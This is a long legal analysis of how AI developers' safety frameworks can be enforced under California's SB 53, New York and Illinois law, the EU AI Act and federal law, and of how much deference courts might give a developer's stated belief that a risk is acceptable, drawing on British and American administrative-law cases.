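Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary policy alongside the document they wrote for SB 53, an arrangement the statute does not directly address. The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". This definition depends on what a document does, so Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could meet it whatever the company calls it. On this reading, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for a breach of either document.

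The companies can reasonably argue that their additional safety policies are not binding under SB 53. The law requires "a" framework, each company has published one and identified it as such, and the penalty is for failing to comply with "its own" framework. If every additional safety policy became binding, companies would have a reason to stop publishing them. A court would probably accept this argument if the company had clearly separated the documents. It would be less likely to accept it if the compliance document referred readers to the voluntary policy for the actual thresholds, because the company would then have made those thresholds part of its legal framework.

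The argument also depends on which danger the promise addresses. SB 53 may not cover the danger from models that automate AI research unless the developer links it to weapons, crimes a model commits without human supervision, or loss of control.

The ban on misleading statements can cover the voluntary policy even if the duty to comply does not. A company that writes "we filter all requests about nerve agents" when it has no such filter has misdescribed how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document contains the sentence. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because a company that sincerely meant to keep it made no false statement about its intentions. The exemption for honest, reasonable statements also applies. A company therefore gains a defence by moving a firm promise from the compliance document to the voluntary one, even if the wording stays the same.

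### California's Unfair Competition Law

More people can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff sue over a breach of almost any other statute. The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue without having lost anything. They can seek an injunction, repayment of money the company obtained from its victims, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The injunction matters most, because SB 53 provides only a money penalty when a company breaches its framework.

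Since voters approved Proposition 64 in 2004, private plaintiffs can sue only if they have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the practice. A subscriber might say that they would not have paid for a model if they had known its developer was ignoring its safety policy. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss from people who had bought locks wrongly labelled as made in the USA. An advocacy group can qualify by diverting staff time to counter the practice, under *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), although time spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. Someone who only fears a catastrophe does not qualify, because they have lost no money. Private plaintiffs who succeed can get an injunction and their money back, but not damages.

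It is unclear whether anyone other than the Attorney General can base an Unfair Competition Law claim on SB 53. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue to recover "a civil penalty described in this section". That restriction does not mention injunctions, although lawyers often describe the statute as enforceable by the Attorney General alone. SB 53 also preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law", and the Unfair Competition Law predates it.

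California precedent helps private plaintiffs. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's Supreme Court allowed customers to base an unfair-competition claim on a federal banking law, although Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law directly. California's legislature can block such claims, as it did in the state's consumer privacy act, which bars its use as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 has no equivalent provision. Developers can still argue that legislators wanted one public official to decide when a dispute about catastrophic risk belongs in court, and that private injunctions would defeat that purpose. SB 53's text favours the plaintiffs, but no appellate court has settled the question.

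Even a plaintiff with standing is limited by the framework's wording. If a company promised to release a model only after determining that the risk was acceptable, an injunction enforcing that promise would require the company to make that determination before release. The company could then find the risk acceptable and release the same model.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, from March 2026, closely follows California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same duty to comply with a framework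 and the same exemption, which covers only statements. A developer that phrases its framework as a belief gets the same extra defence in both states.

New York's drafters made one change that could help a challenger. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. If a company explains its release decision only by saying "we determine that the risk is acceptable", its framework might not comply, and failing to publish a compliant framework is itself a violation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also make rules to implement the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could probably define "in detail", but it is doubtful that it could forbid belief wording, since the act gives it no express power to set safety standards.

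The act also addresses a company's incentive to put off deciding whether an incident has occurred. A developer must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours of either determining that one has occurred or learning facts that would support "a reasonable belief" that one has. The second deadline applies even if the company has not reached a conclusion. The act has no similar rule for the thresholds in a company's framework.

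The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). The original bill set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Under Section 1427, the act creates no private right of action but preserves existing remedies, so consumers could still use New York's general law against deceptive business practices if they met its requirements. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

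Illinois enacted a third such law in July 2026. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and the penalties are the same as New York's. It also requires an annual independent audit, which gives the attorney general a regular source of information. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. Large developers must publish and follow a framework and undergo audits from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors must see unredacted versions of the published documents and report any material departure from the act's requirements. The developer cannot tie their pay to the result, and the attorney general gets a redacted copy of the report.

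An auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act. If the framework requires only a determination, an auditor could check that the determination was recorded and find nothing wrong, however weak the reasoning. The audit would be more useful if a clause specified the tests the developer must run.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not yet require developers to hire them. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two bills that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. One creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. The registry is due by 1 January 2029, and Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that unregistered people may not carry out covered audits from that date. A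 covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so it could include checking how a company follows its own safety framework.

### The European Union

European law relies less on the wording of the company's own framework. Article 55 of the EU AI Act directly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", roughly those with large-scale effects across the Union. This duty does not depend on what the provider believes, so a company that honestly judged its safeguards adequate could still have failed to mitigate the risk.

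Belief wording reappears in the code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply. Signatories undertake to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable", and in practice the signatory makes that determination. But it must define its acceptance criteria in advance, justify them and allow a safety margin. It must also send the EU's AI Office its framework and a report on each model explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, whereas an American prosecutor would need a subpoena to get those reasons.

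OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The act still binds a company that refuses, but the company must show by other means that it meets its duties. Signing doesn't guarantee immunity either, because the legal duty comes from the act and the code is a way to demonstrate compliance.

Only the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce these duties on general-purpose models. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a company offers to take safety measures during an investigation, the Commission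 can make the offer legally binding by formal decision.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and an honest but careless belief is no defence to negligence. The main obstacle for an outsider is getting the Commission to act. Businesses that build on a model can file a formal complaint about its provider, and a panel of independent scientists can issue an alert, but neither can force the Commission to impose a fine.

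### Federal enforcement, and whether federal law displaces the states

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act, including a company's failure to do what its published policies promise. Private citizens cannot sue under that section. A first offence usually leads to an order to stop, without a fine, but violating the order can lead to large penalties. Facebook agreed to an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating it. An AI developer under a similar order would risk much larger penalties for breaking a safety promise than it does now. But the commission chooses which cases to bring, and deception is harder to show when a company has promised to act on its own judgment.

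On 29 September 2026 developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes its commitments as voluntary in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anyone could check whether a company had hired an auditor by then, since the promise does not depend on the company's beliefs. But the accord gives nobody a right to sue a company that fails to hire one. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could face action under the laws on misleading statements.

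No federal measure described so far displaces the state laws. A White House executive order from late 2025 tried to limit them through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, IAPP reports. Such an order cannot repeal a state statute, but a resulting lawsuit might persuade a court to strike one down. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, proposed a draft bill, which has no legal force, to stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November, still advised California on how to implement SB 53 and described the federal government as grappling with similar questions.

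If Congress passes such a bill, SB 53 will no longer apply to the extent that the new law preempts it. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency could therefore override a particular duty by contract, without a vote in Congress, but only if the developer could not comply with both the duty and the contract.

A separate clause lets developers follow a designated federal standard instead of California's incident-reporting rules. As worded, it covers only those rules, so a company that used it would still have to comply with its own framework. New York's version has the same limit. Latham & Watkins describes the Illinois version more broadly, as a way to satisfy the act through equivalent federal requirements.

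### Customers and others who relied on the promise

A customer can enforce a safety framework as a contract only if the framework is part of their agreement with the developer. Most paying customers agree to terms of service, which do not automatically include a policy published elsewhere on the company's website. A large customer, such as a bank or hospital, could negotiate a contract that requires the developer to follow a named version of the framework and give notice of changes. It could then sue over a breach without a regulator's help. But it would normally recover only its own losses, so it might recover very little for a reckless release that harmed nobody.

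Someone without a contract might use promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets a court enforce a promise because a person reasonably relied on it. The promise must be clear, the developer must have had reason to expect the reliance, and the person must have been harmed by relying on it. "We will not release this model without these safeguards" might be clear enough, but "we would strongly consider pausing" almost certainly would not be. A developer can also argue that nobody could reasonably have relied on the old version of a policy because it had reserved the right to revise it.

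Members of the public who never used the product are in the weakest position. They could claim to be intended beneficiaries of a contract between the developer and a customer, but a court would want evidence that both parties meant to benefit them and to let them enforce it. Commercial contracts often exclude such third-party rights.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI has made further promises because it began as a charity. State attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business in October 2025, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. California's attorney general recorded the terms in a memorandum of understanding, and Delaware's did so in a statement of no objection.

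Under these terms, the nonprofit keeps control of the business. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The rule about shareholders gives a challenger an argument that most frameworks don't. If board papers showed that the directors had approved a risky release to help a share sale, an attorney general could allege a breach on the ground that they had considered something they had promised to ignore. The attorney general wouldn't have to prove how dangerous the model was, or even that the directors' view of the risk was unreasonable.

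The committee's power is less useful to a challenger, because the committee is free not to use it. If the committee reviews a model and doesn't block it, that doesn't by itself mean OpenAI broke its commitment. The undertakings leave enforcement mainly to the two attorneys general, who would probably ask a court to order compliance or to protect the charity's assets. A user or a rival company would struggle to show any right to enforce the undertakings.

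### How large the penalties are

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune (December 2026). That is roughly $95,000 a minute, so the company takes in the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 in ten and a half minutes.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time OpenAI takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 10½ minutes |
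| New York or Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| SB 53 before the 2025 amendments | $10 million | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| New York's original bill, each later violation | $30 million | 5 hours 15 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3 per cent of turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

The EU's maximum fine is 1,500 times California's for a company of this size. The gap would be somewhat smaller today, because the EU calculates its fine from the previous financial year's turnover and OpenAI has been growing. SB 53's fixed cap is largest relative to revenue for the smallest companies it covers. A developer with annual revenue just above $500 million would earn the $1 million in about 17.5 hours.

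The penalty is also small compared with the cost of obeying. If holding back a model for a week cost OpenAI only 1 per cent of that week's revenue, it would lose about $9.6 million. If it released the model, was sued and lost, it would pay at most $1 million for a single violation, so a company that cared only about money would go ahead with the release.

The total penalty depends on how many violations a court finds, and SB 53 does not define how to count them. A release that breaches a framework might count as one violation, or the Attorney General might argue for one per broken clause or per day. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the number of violations can matter far more than the penalty for each one. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, under that law and its companion on false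 advertising. The penalty was $1,250 a violation, and the total was so high because the company had sent out so many misleading communications. A false safety claim repeated to millions of customers could therefore produce far more violations than a secret decision to release an unsafe model, which might produce only one.

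## How courts treat an official's belief, and whether a company gets the same deference

A judge hearing a case over a safety framework must decide how closely to examine the developer's stated belief. Judges have the most experience doing this with public officials, because legislation often lets a minister or an agency act "if satisfied" of something, or if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it. British and American courts now usually check more than whether the official was honest, but they rarely substitute their own view. Their reasons for this deference mostly concern government, so a company cannot simply claim the same treatment.

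### "Reasonable cause to believe"

In May 1940 the British Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, ordered the detention of Robert Liversidge, a businessman. A wartime regulation allowed this if the minister had "reasonable cause to believe" that a person had hostile associations and therefore needed to be controlled. Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and asked what the minister's grounds were. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused by four votes to one to make the minister answer. The majority held that he needed only to think he had reasonable cause and to act in good faith.

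Viscount Maugham accepted that the phrase would normally require real grounds. He thought this regulation was different because the need to control a suspect was a question of policy, the minister could act on hearsay, and much of his information was too confidential to disclose in court. The minister also answered to Parliament and had to report to it monthly on the detentions. The majority therefore relied on the minister's position and the war at least as much as on the regulation's wording.

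Lord Atkin dissented. He pointed out that "If A has a broken ankle" does not mean "if A thinks that he has" one, and that an outsider can likewise check whether there is reasonable cause. If good faith were the only limit, he asked, "who could dispute it or disputing it prove the opposite?" The first version of the regulation, from September 1939, let the minister detain people "if satisfied" that it was necessary, and the government replaced it two months later. Other wartime regulations used both "if satisfied" and "reasonable cause", apparently on purpose. The ordinary law applied an objective test to police constables who made arrests, and to company directors, who were liable for untrue statements unless they proved that they had reasonable ground to believe them.

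Atkin's method of comparing phrases can help either side in a dispute about a framework. A company that writes "we reasonably believe" in one clause and "we determine" in another has shown it knows the difference. A court would then have good reason to enforce "reasonably" where it appears, and less reason to read it into clauses that omit it.

Under Atkin's test, a detention was still lawful if the minister had reasonable information that later proved wrong. In the companion case of Benjamin Greene, the Home Secretary had supplied particulars and stated his reasons under oath, and Atkin agreed that Greene's appeal should fail.

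Kiefel (2017), then Australia's chief justice, writes in *Judicial Courage and the Decorum of Dissent* that legal scholars disagreed about the decision at the time. The House of Lords eventually sided with Atkin in *Regina v Inland Revenue Commissioners ex parte Rossminster Ltd* (1979). Tax officers had searched homes and offices linked to a banking group and taken large quantities of papers. The law allowed them to seize anything they had "reasonable cause to believe" might be evidence of tax fraud. Lord Diplock said the grounds for that belief had to be strong enough to convince a reasonable person, so an officer's honest opinion did not settle the matter. Green (2021), in *In this country amid the clash of arms*, quotes Diplock's verdict that the wartime majority had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong".

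Rossminster still lost, because the House of Lords let the tax authority keep its grounds secret to protect a criminal investigation and presumed that the officers had acted lawfully. The challengers therefore needed facts that were inconsistent with reasonable cause. They had lists showing how quickly the documents were seized, but the number of officers working at once could explain the speed. Lord Diplock added that in an ordinary trial for trespass to goods, the officers would have had to prove their grounds. The burden of proof depended on the type of proceeding, even though the statutory words and the objective test stayed the same.

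The House of Lords applied the same approach in *T.C. Coombs* (1991). It held that a tax inspector's opinion was not unreasonable merely because the tax authority gave no evidence to defend it, since a duty of confidentiality could credibly explain the silence.

A challenger who persuades a court to apply an objective test may therefore still lose for lack of evidence. Some of these obstacles are lower in a case against a company. California law presumes that officials have performed their duties properly, but not that private developers have. A company can ask the judge to restrict who sees its trade secrets, but it will usually have to produce the relevant documents. The Attorney General would still have to prove the violation.

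### When the official need only be "satisfied"

Many frameworks use words closer to the regulation's first version, such as "determine" or "conclude". When interpreting such words, British courts have checked several things besides whether the decision-maker was honest.

The starting point is *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). The town council had licensed a cinema to open on Sundays on condition that it admitted no children under fifteen, even with an adult. The statute let the council impose such conditions as it thought fit. The Court of Appeal held that a council must consider what the statute requires it to consider and ignore what is irrelevant. If it does both, a court can intervene only when the decision is "so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could ever have come to it". Lord Greene said that proving this would require "something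 overwhelming", which the cinema did not have.

This standard, now called Wednesbury unreasonableness, is far looser than asking whether the judge finds a decision reasonable. Lord Greene justified it by saying that Parliament had entrusted the decision to the council, which had the knowledge and experience to make it. If a court used the same standard for a developer, the Attorney General would have to show that no sensible developer could have released the model. But under *Wednesbury* a court can also intervene if the decision-maker weighed the wrong things, even if the result was sensible.

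*Secretary of State for Education and Science v. Tameside MBC* (1976) shows how much this can matter. That May, voters in Tameside, near Manchester, elected a council that had promised to keep the area's selective grammar schools. The previous council had planned to abolish them in September. The education secretary could give a council orders "if satisfied" that it was acting unreasonably, and on 11 June he ordered the new council to carry out the old plan.

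The minister lost in the House of Lords even though nobody doubted his good faith. Lord Wilberforce accepted that the words "if satisfied" might exclude review of a pure judgment, but said that where a judgment depends on facts, a court must ask whether those facts exist and whether the minister took them into account. Several of the minister's factual points, about staff appointments, building work and planned courses, did not hold up during the case. His remaining concern was how to select pupils for 240 grammar school places from about 3,000 pupils changing schools, and a well-tried selection method already existed.

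Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". Both parts of that test are useful for challenging a developer's determination about an AI model. Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if it determines that the safeguards will stop a determined attacker, but its executives approve the release after seeing test results only for casual users. They may honestly believe the safeguards are adequate, but they have answered a different question. If they had asked the right question but relied on tests of an earlier version with different safeguards, they might have failed to take reasonable steps to inform themselves.

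The duty to investigate has limits. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court said the public body generally decides how much to investigate. A court steps in only if no reasonable body could have thought the inquiry sufficient. A developer that ran three good tests would probably meet this standard, even if independent experts would have run ten.

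California judges do not have to follow these British decisions, but the decisions do counter one argument a developer might make, that words like "we determine" let a court examine only whether the developer was sincere.

### How American courts review an agency's reasons

American courts review federal agencies mainly under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires them to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a 1977 federal rule that required manufacturers to fit cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The responsible agency cancelled the rule in 1981, saying it could no longer predict a significant gain in safety because manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in almost all new cars and drivers could easily detach them.

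The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts lead to its choice. It listed four ways in which an agency can fail, and each could also occur in a decision to release a model:

1. The agency relied on something Congress did not intend it to consider. A developer might count a rival's launch date as a reason to find its own safeguards adequate.
2. It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. A developer might test a chatbot alone when customers will connect it to other software.
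3. Its explanation contradicts the evidence it had. The approval might describe the filters as robust when the attached report lists dozens of successful attacks.
4. Its conclusion is too implausible to be a mere difference of view or a product of expertise.

All nine justices agreed that the agency had failed to consider an obvious alternative, requiring airbags without the option of automatic belts. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. These belts stay fastened unless the driver detaches them, while ordinary belts must be buckled on each trip, so automatic belts might have increased belt use among people who don't bother to buckle up. The agency had pointed to substantial uncertainty about this effect. The Court accepted that agencies must often act without conclusive data, but it held that they must explain why the uncertainty supports their decision. A developer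 that answered every criticism by saying the science is young would fail this test.

A court applying *State Farm* looks only at the reasons the agency gave when it acted, a rule that comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers benefit from shares they bought during its reorganisation, because it believed court decisions on managers' duties had settled the question. The Supreme Court found that they had not, and refused to uphold the order on grounds the commission had not given. The commission then reached the same result for its own policy reasons, and in 1947 the Court upheld that decision.

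The *Chenery* rule does not apply to private defendants, so a company sued over a defective product can defend it with studies commissioned after the accident. But a promise about the developer's belief limits the use of later evidence in a similar way, because the developer keeps or breaks the promise on the day of release. A study done six months later cannot show what the chief executive believed that day, even if it shows that the model was safe.

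The second *Chenery* decision also shows that a challenger may gain little from winning. When an agency's reasons fail, the court usually sends the decision back, and the agency may reach the same decision with a better explanation. A developer under an injunction could likewise reach the same determination again with better reasons. A money penalty would still stand, because a better determination later would not undo the first violation.

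Courts do not have to accept a stated reason that is plainly not the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said he had added a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. Records showed that he had wanted the question from early on and had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the explanation was contrived and sent the decision back. Judges seldom reject an official's stated reason in this way. The challengers succeeded because they had unusually good access to internal documents. Opponents of a private company routinely obtain such documents in civil litigation.

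### Predictions that nobody can test yet

A developer will prefer to cite *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. Nobody had yet built a permanent store, so this assumption was a forecast. The Supreme Court upheld it without dissent, holding that courts should generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

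The comparison with AI is fairly close. No experiment can settle beforehand how often attackers will defeat a safeguard once millions of people use it, so a developer can only predict it. A judge who demanded certainty would in effect ban the release, and SB 53 does not ban it.

However, the commission had largely earned this deference by discussing the uncertainties openly, using the assumption for a limited purpose, and making cautious assumptions elsewhere that might offset an error. The Court also distinguished scientific predictions from "simple findings of fact". That fewer than one in a hundred attacks succeeded in last month's test would be a finding of fact, which a court can check against the log, while the claim that the same rate will hold after release is a prediction. A developer that treats the two alike is asking for more deference than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received.

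The Court decided *State Farm* eighteen days after *Baltimore Gas*. Together, the cases suggest that courts defer most to an agency that has disclosed its doubts and addressed them, and much less to one that mentions doubt only to avoid explaining its decision.

### Where "deem" left almost nothing to review

*Webster v. Doe* (1988) is the strongest American authority for a developer that wrote "we determine". A statute allowed the director of the Central Intelligence Agency to dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States. The agency dismissed a technician, known in court as John Doe, after he told it that he was gay. The Supreme Court noted that Congress had not written "whenever the dismissal is necessary". It held that the word "deem", together with the agency's need for secrecy and loyalty, left courts no meaningful standard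 for judging the decision. Doe could still pursue his claim that the dismissal violated the Constitution.

The Court drew the same distinction as the one between "only if the risk is acceptable" and "only if we deem the risk acceptable". But the case also depended on the fact that Congress had chosen the word, for the head of an intelligence service, in a statute about national security, whereas the developer chooses its own verb and benefits from it.

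The Court also remarked that a judge could hardly assess the dismissal without letting lawyers cross-examine the director about his views on national security, which it considered out of the question. But lawyers in civil cases routinely question chief executives under oath about what they knew and believed, within limits that protect senior executives from harassment. So even if "we determine" requires only an honest belief, a court has a way to find out whether the company held that belief.

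### Who decides what a framework means

A court must decide what a company's promise means before it can decide whether the company kept it. For forty years, American courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean. Courts still review agencies' factual findings and policy choices deferentially. The Court also recognised that Congress may give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to regulate as "appropriate", and that judges must then respect that discretion within its legal limits.

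*Loper Bright* does not bind California courts when they interpret California statutes. They follow *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), giving an agency's reading as much weight as the circumstances justify but making the final decision themselves. Under either approach, a developer would have no special authority over the meaning of "catastrophic risk" or "comply" in SB 53.

The meaning of the framework itself is a harder question, because the developer wrote it. The closest American parallel is the deference that agencies receive when they interpret their own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, challenged the Department of Veterans Affairs' reading of the word "relevant" in one of its rules. The Supreme Court narrowly kept this type of deference but restricted it. The table applies its conditions to a developer:

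| Condition for deference to an agency | A developer reading its own framework |
|---|---|
| The rule is still ambiguous after the court has tried every ordinary method of interpretation | Often met, because many frameworks are vague |
| The agency's reading is reasonable | Excludes a reading that leaves the clause with no effect |
| It is the agency's official position | A published interpretation would qualify more easily than a spokesperson's remark |
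| It draws on the agency's expertise | Plausible for a technical term such as "jailbreak", but not for whether "if" means "only if" |
| It reflects considered judgment and causes no unfair surprise | Fails if the company first offers the reading after someone accuses it of a breach |

The last two conditions would matter most in practice. Anthropic's policy, for example, leaves it unclear whether a heavily redacted report needs outside review when none of its named insiders considers the redactions significant. That is a question of grammar and purpose, and an AI company is no better placed than a judge to answer it. OpenAI has already relied on its own reading of its framework to answer an accusation.

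Justice Antonin Scalia came to oppose deferring to an agency's interpretation of its own rules, because that deference gives the agency a reason to write them vaguely. The objection is stronger for a developer, which has money at stake in how its commitments are interpreted. Courts usually treat private drafters the opposite way, and when a standard contract is ambiguous, they often prefer the reading of the side that didn't write it.

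In one British case, a private body received this kind of deference. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal reviewed decisions of a City of London panel that policed company takeovers without statutory power. The court said the panel should have considerable latitude in interpreting its own code, partly because it could change the code at any time. A developer can also change its framework, but it would be judging itself, whereas the panel was judging a dispute between other companies. SB 53 also requires a developer to publish and justify any material change. If a court accepted any convenient reading of the framework, the developer could change a rule in substance without publishing or justifying the change.

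### Whether SB 53 delegates power to developers

Officials get deference largely because a legislature gave them the decision. Lord Greene relied on this in *Wednesbury*, and so did the Supreme Court in *Webster*. A developer could argue that California likewise gave developers the decision when it told them to write their own frameworks and set a penalty for breaking them. On this argument, the legislature knowingly left the standard to developers and should expect courts to respect their choices.

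SB 53 leaves the content of a framework mostly to the company. But it does not give the company the power to decide whether it has complied, and the Attorney General can take that question to court. The education secretary in *Tameside* was using a power that Parliament had given him, whereas a developer was already free to release models and is now subject to a promise that SB 53 makes it keep.

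This argument about delegation can also confuse what a clause requires with how much deference the company gets. A company that promised only to determine something, and honestly did so, wins because its promise was weak, and it needs no deference. Deference matters when the clause requires more, as in "we reasonably believe", because the court must then decide whether to apply its own idea of reasonableness or the much looser *Wednesbury* standard. Under *Wednesbury*, the developer's promise would sound objective but be almost impossible to break.

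When legislatures give regulatory power to private bodies, courts usually check that a public body supervises them. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and their workers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, needs the Securities and Exchange Commission's approval for its rules, and the commission can overturn its disciplinary decisions. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions. By contrast, no California agency approves a developer's framework before it takes effect.

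These cases are not a close match for SB 53, because a developer's framework binds only the developer. For the same reason, SB 53 is unlikely to be an unconstitutional delegation. A California case, *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), is more relevant. Voters in Alhambra had proposed tying firefighters' pay to the average paid by the city and county of Los Angeles. The state's Supreme Court found no improper delegation, partly because Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay its firefighters, which protected Alhambra's taxpayers from an inflated figure. A company writing a safety rule for itself has the opposite incentive, so the public has no comparable protection from a lax rule.

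### Expertise, procedure and accountability

The best argument for giving developers some deference is that they have seen far more of their model's behaviour than any judge, and on some technical points they may know more than any regulator. A court that relies on rival experts instead may side with the more confident one. A judge who knows that a model later helped an attacker may also find it hard to believe that a careful team could have missed the risk. Developers who expect to be judged this way might write weaker frameworks.

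There is also a democratic argument for judicial restraint, which applies even if the judge has no special trust in the company. California's legislature declined to set a maximum level of risk. A judge who decided that a 2 per cent chance of some disaster was unreasonable, but a 1 per cent chance was not, would be making a choice that the legislature had avoided.

In *Lamden v. La Jolla Shores Clubdominium Homeowners Association* (1999), the California Supreme Court deferred to a private body on similar grounds. A flat owner had complained that the association's board treated termites locally instead of fumigating the whole building. The court deferred to the board's "authority and presumed expertise", on condition that the board had investigated reasonably, acted in good faith and considered the interests of the association and its members. But the owners elected that board, which was spending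 their money on their building, whereas people who might suffer from an AI-assisted attack do not elect the developer's directors.

Developers may also overstate what their expertise covers. An engineer can estimate how likely a safeguard is to fail, but whether the public should accept that risk in return for a useful product is a question of values, on which AI developers have no special authority. Courts already use expert evidence to judge technical decisions by surgeons, drug companies and aircraft makers, and they don't treat a car manufacturer's opinion of its own brakes as they would treat a safety agency's.

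The main objection to giving a company the same deference is its financial interest in the decision. An executive may stand to gain many millions of dollars from an early release, and public law is wary of officials who profit from their own decisions. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the mayor who tried the case received $12 for convicting the defendant and would have received nothing for acquitting him. A product launch is different from a trial, and nobody expects a company to be neutral about its own business. That is a reason to let companies decide when to launch, but it is a poor reason for a judge to assume that they decided well.

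Agencies and companies also follow different procedures. When an American agency makes a rule, it normally publishes a proposal, invites comments and answers the important ones. A judge who defers to the agency can see what critics said and how it replied. A developer might decide in a private meeting and publish a summary. Some developers go further, as Anthropic does with its Risk Reports, but SB 53 does not require public comment on a release. Without a record of the objections, a judge cannot tell whether the company considered them.

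A developer answers to no outside body in the way the Home Secretary answered to Parliament in *Liversidge*. Voters can remove a government that detains the wrong people, and a new president can replace the head of an agency. A developer's executives answer to directors and investors, most of whom benefit if the model sells. Customers can leave, but people harmed by someone else's use of the model may not be customers. Under SB 53, the closest thing to a public check is enforcement by the Attorney General, which strong deference to the company would weaken.

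A court could give weight to the developer's knowledge without applying all of administrative law. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a dispute over on-call pay for firefighters at a meat-packing plant, the Supreme Court said that an agency's opinion did not bind judges. Its weight depended on how thoroughly the agency had considered the question, how sound its reasoning was, and whether it had been consistent. The Court was describing agencies, but those criteria don't depend on holding public office, and judges assess private experts in much the same way.

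On that approach, the judge would interpret the framework independently and give the developer's technical predictions as much weight as the work behind them deserved. A judge might hesitate to contradict the conclusion of a release file that contained the raw results, the staff's objections and a reply to each. A one-page approval signed the night before a launch would carry very little weight, even if the signer knew more about AI than anyone in court.

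## How courts treat a private party's belief

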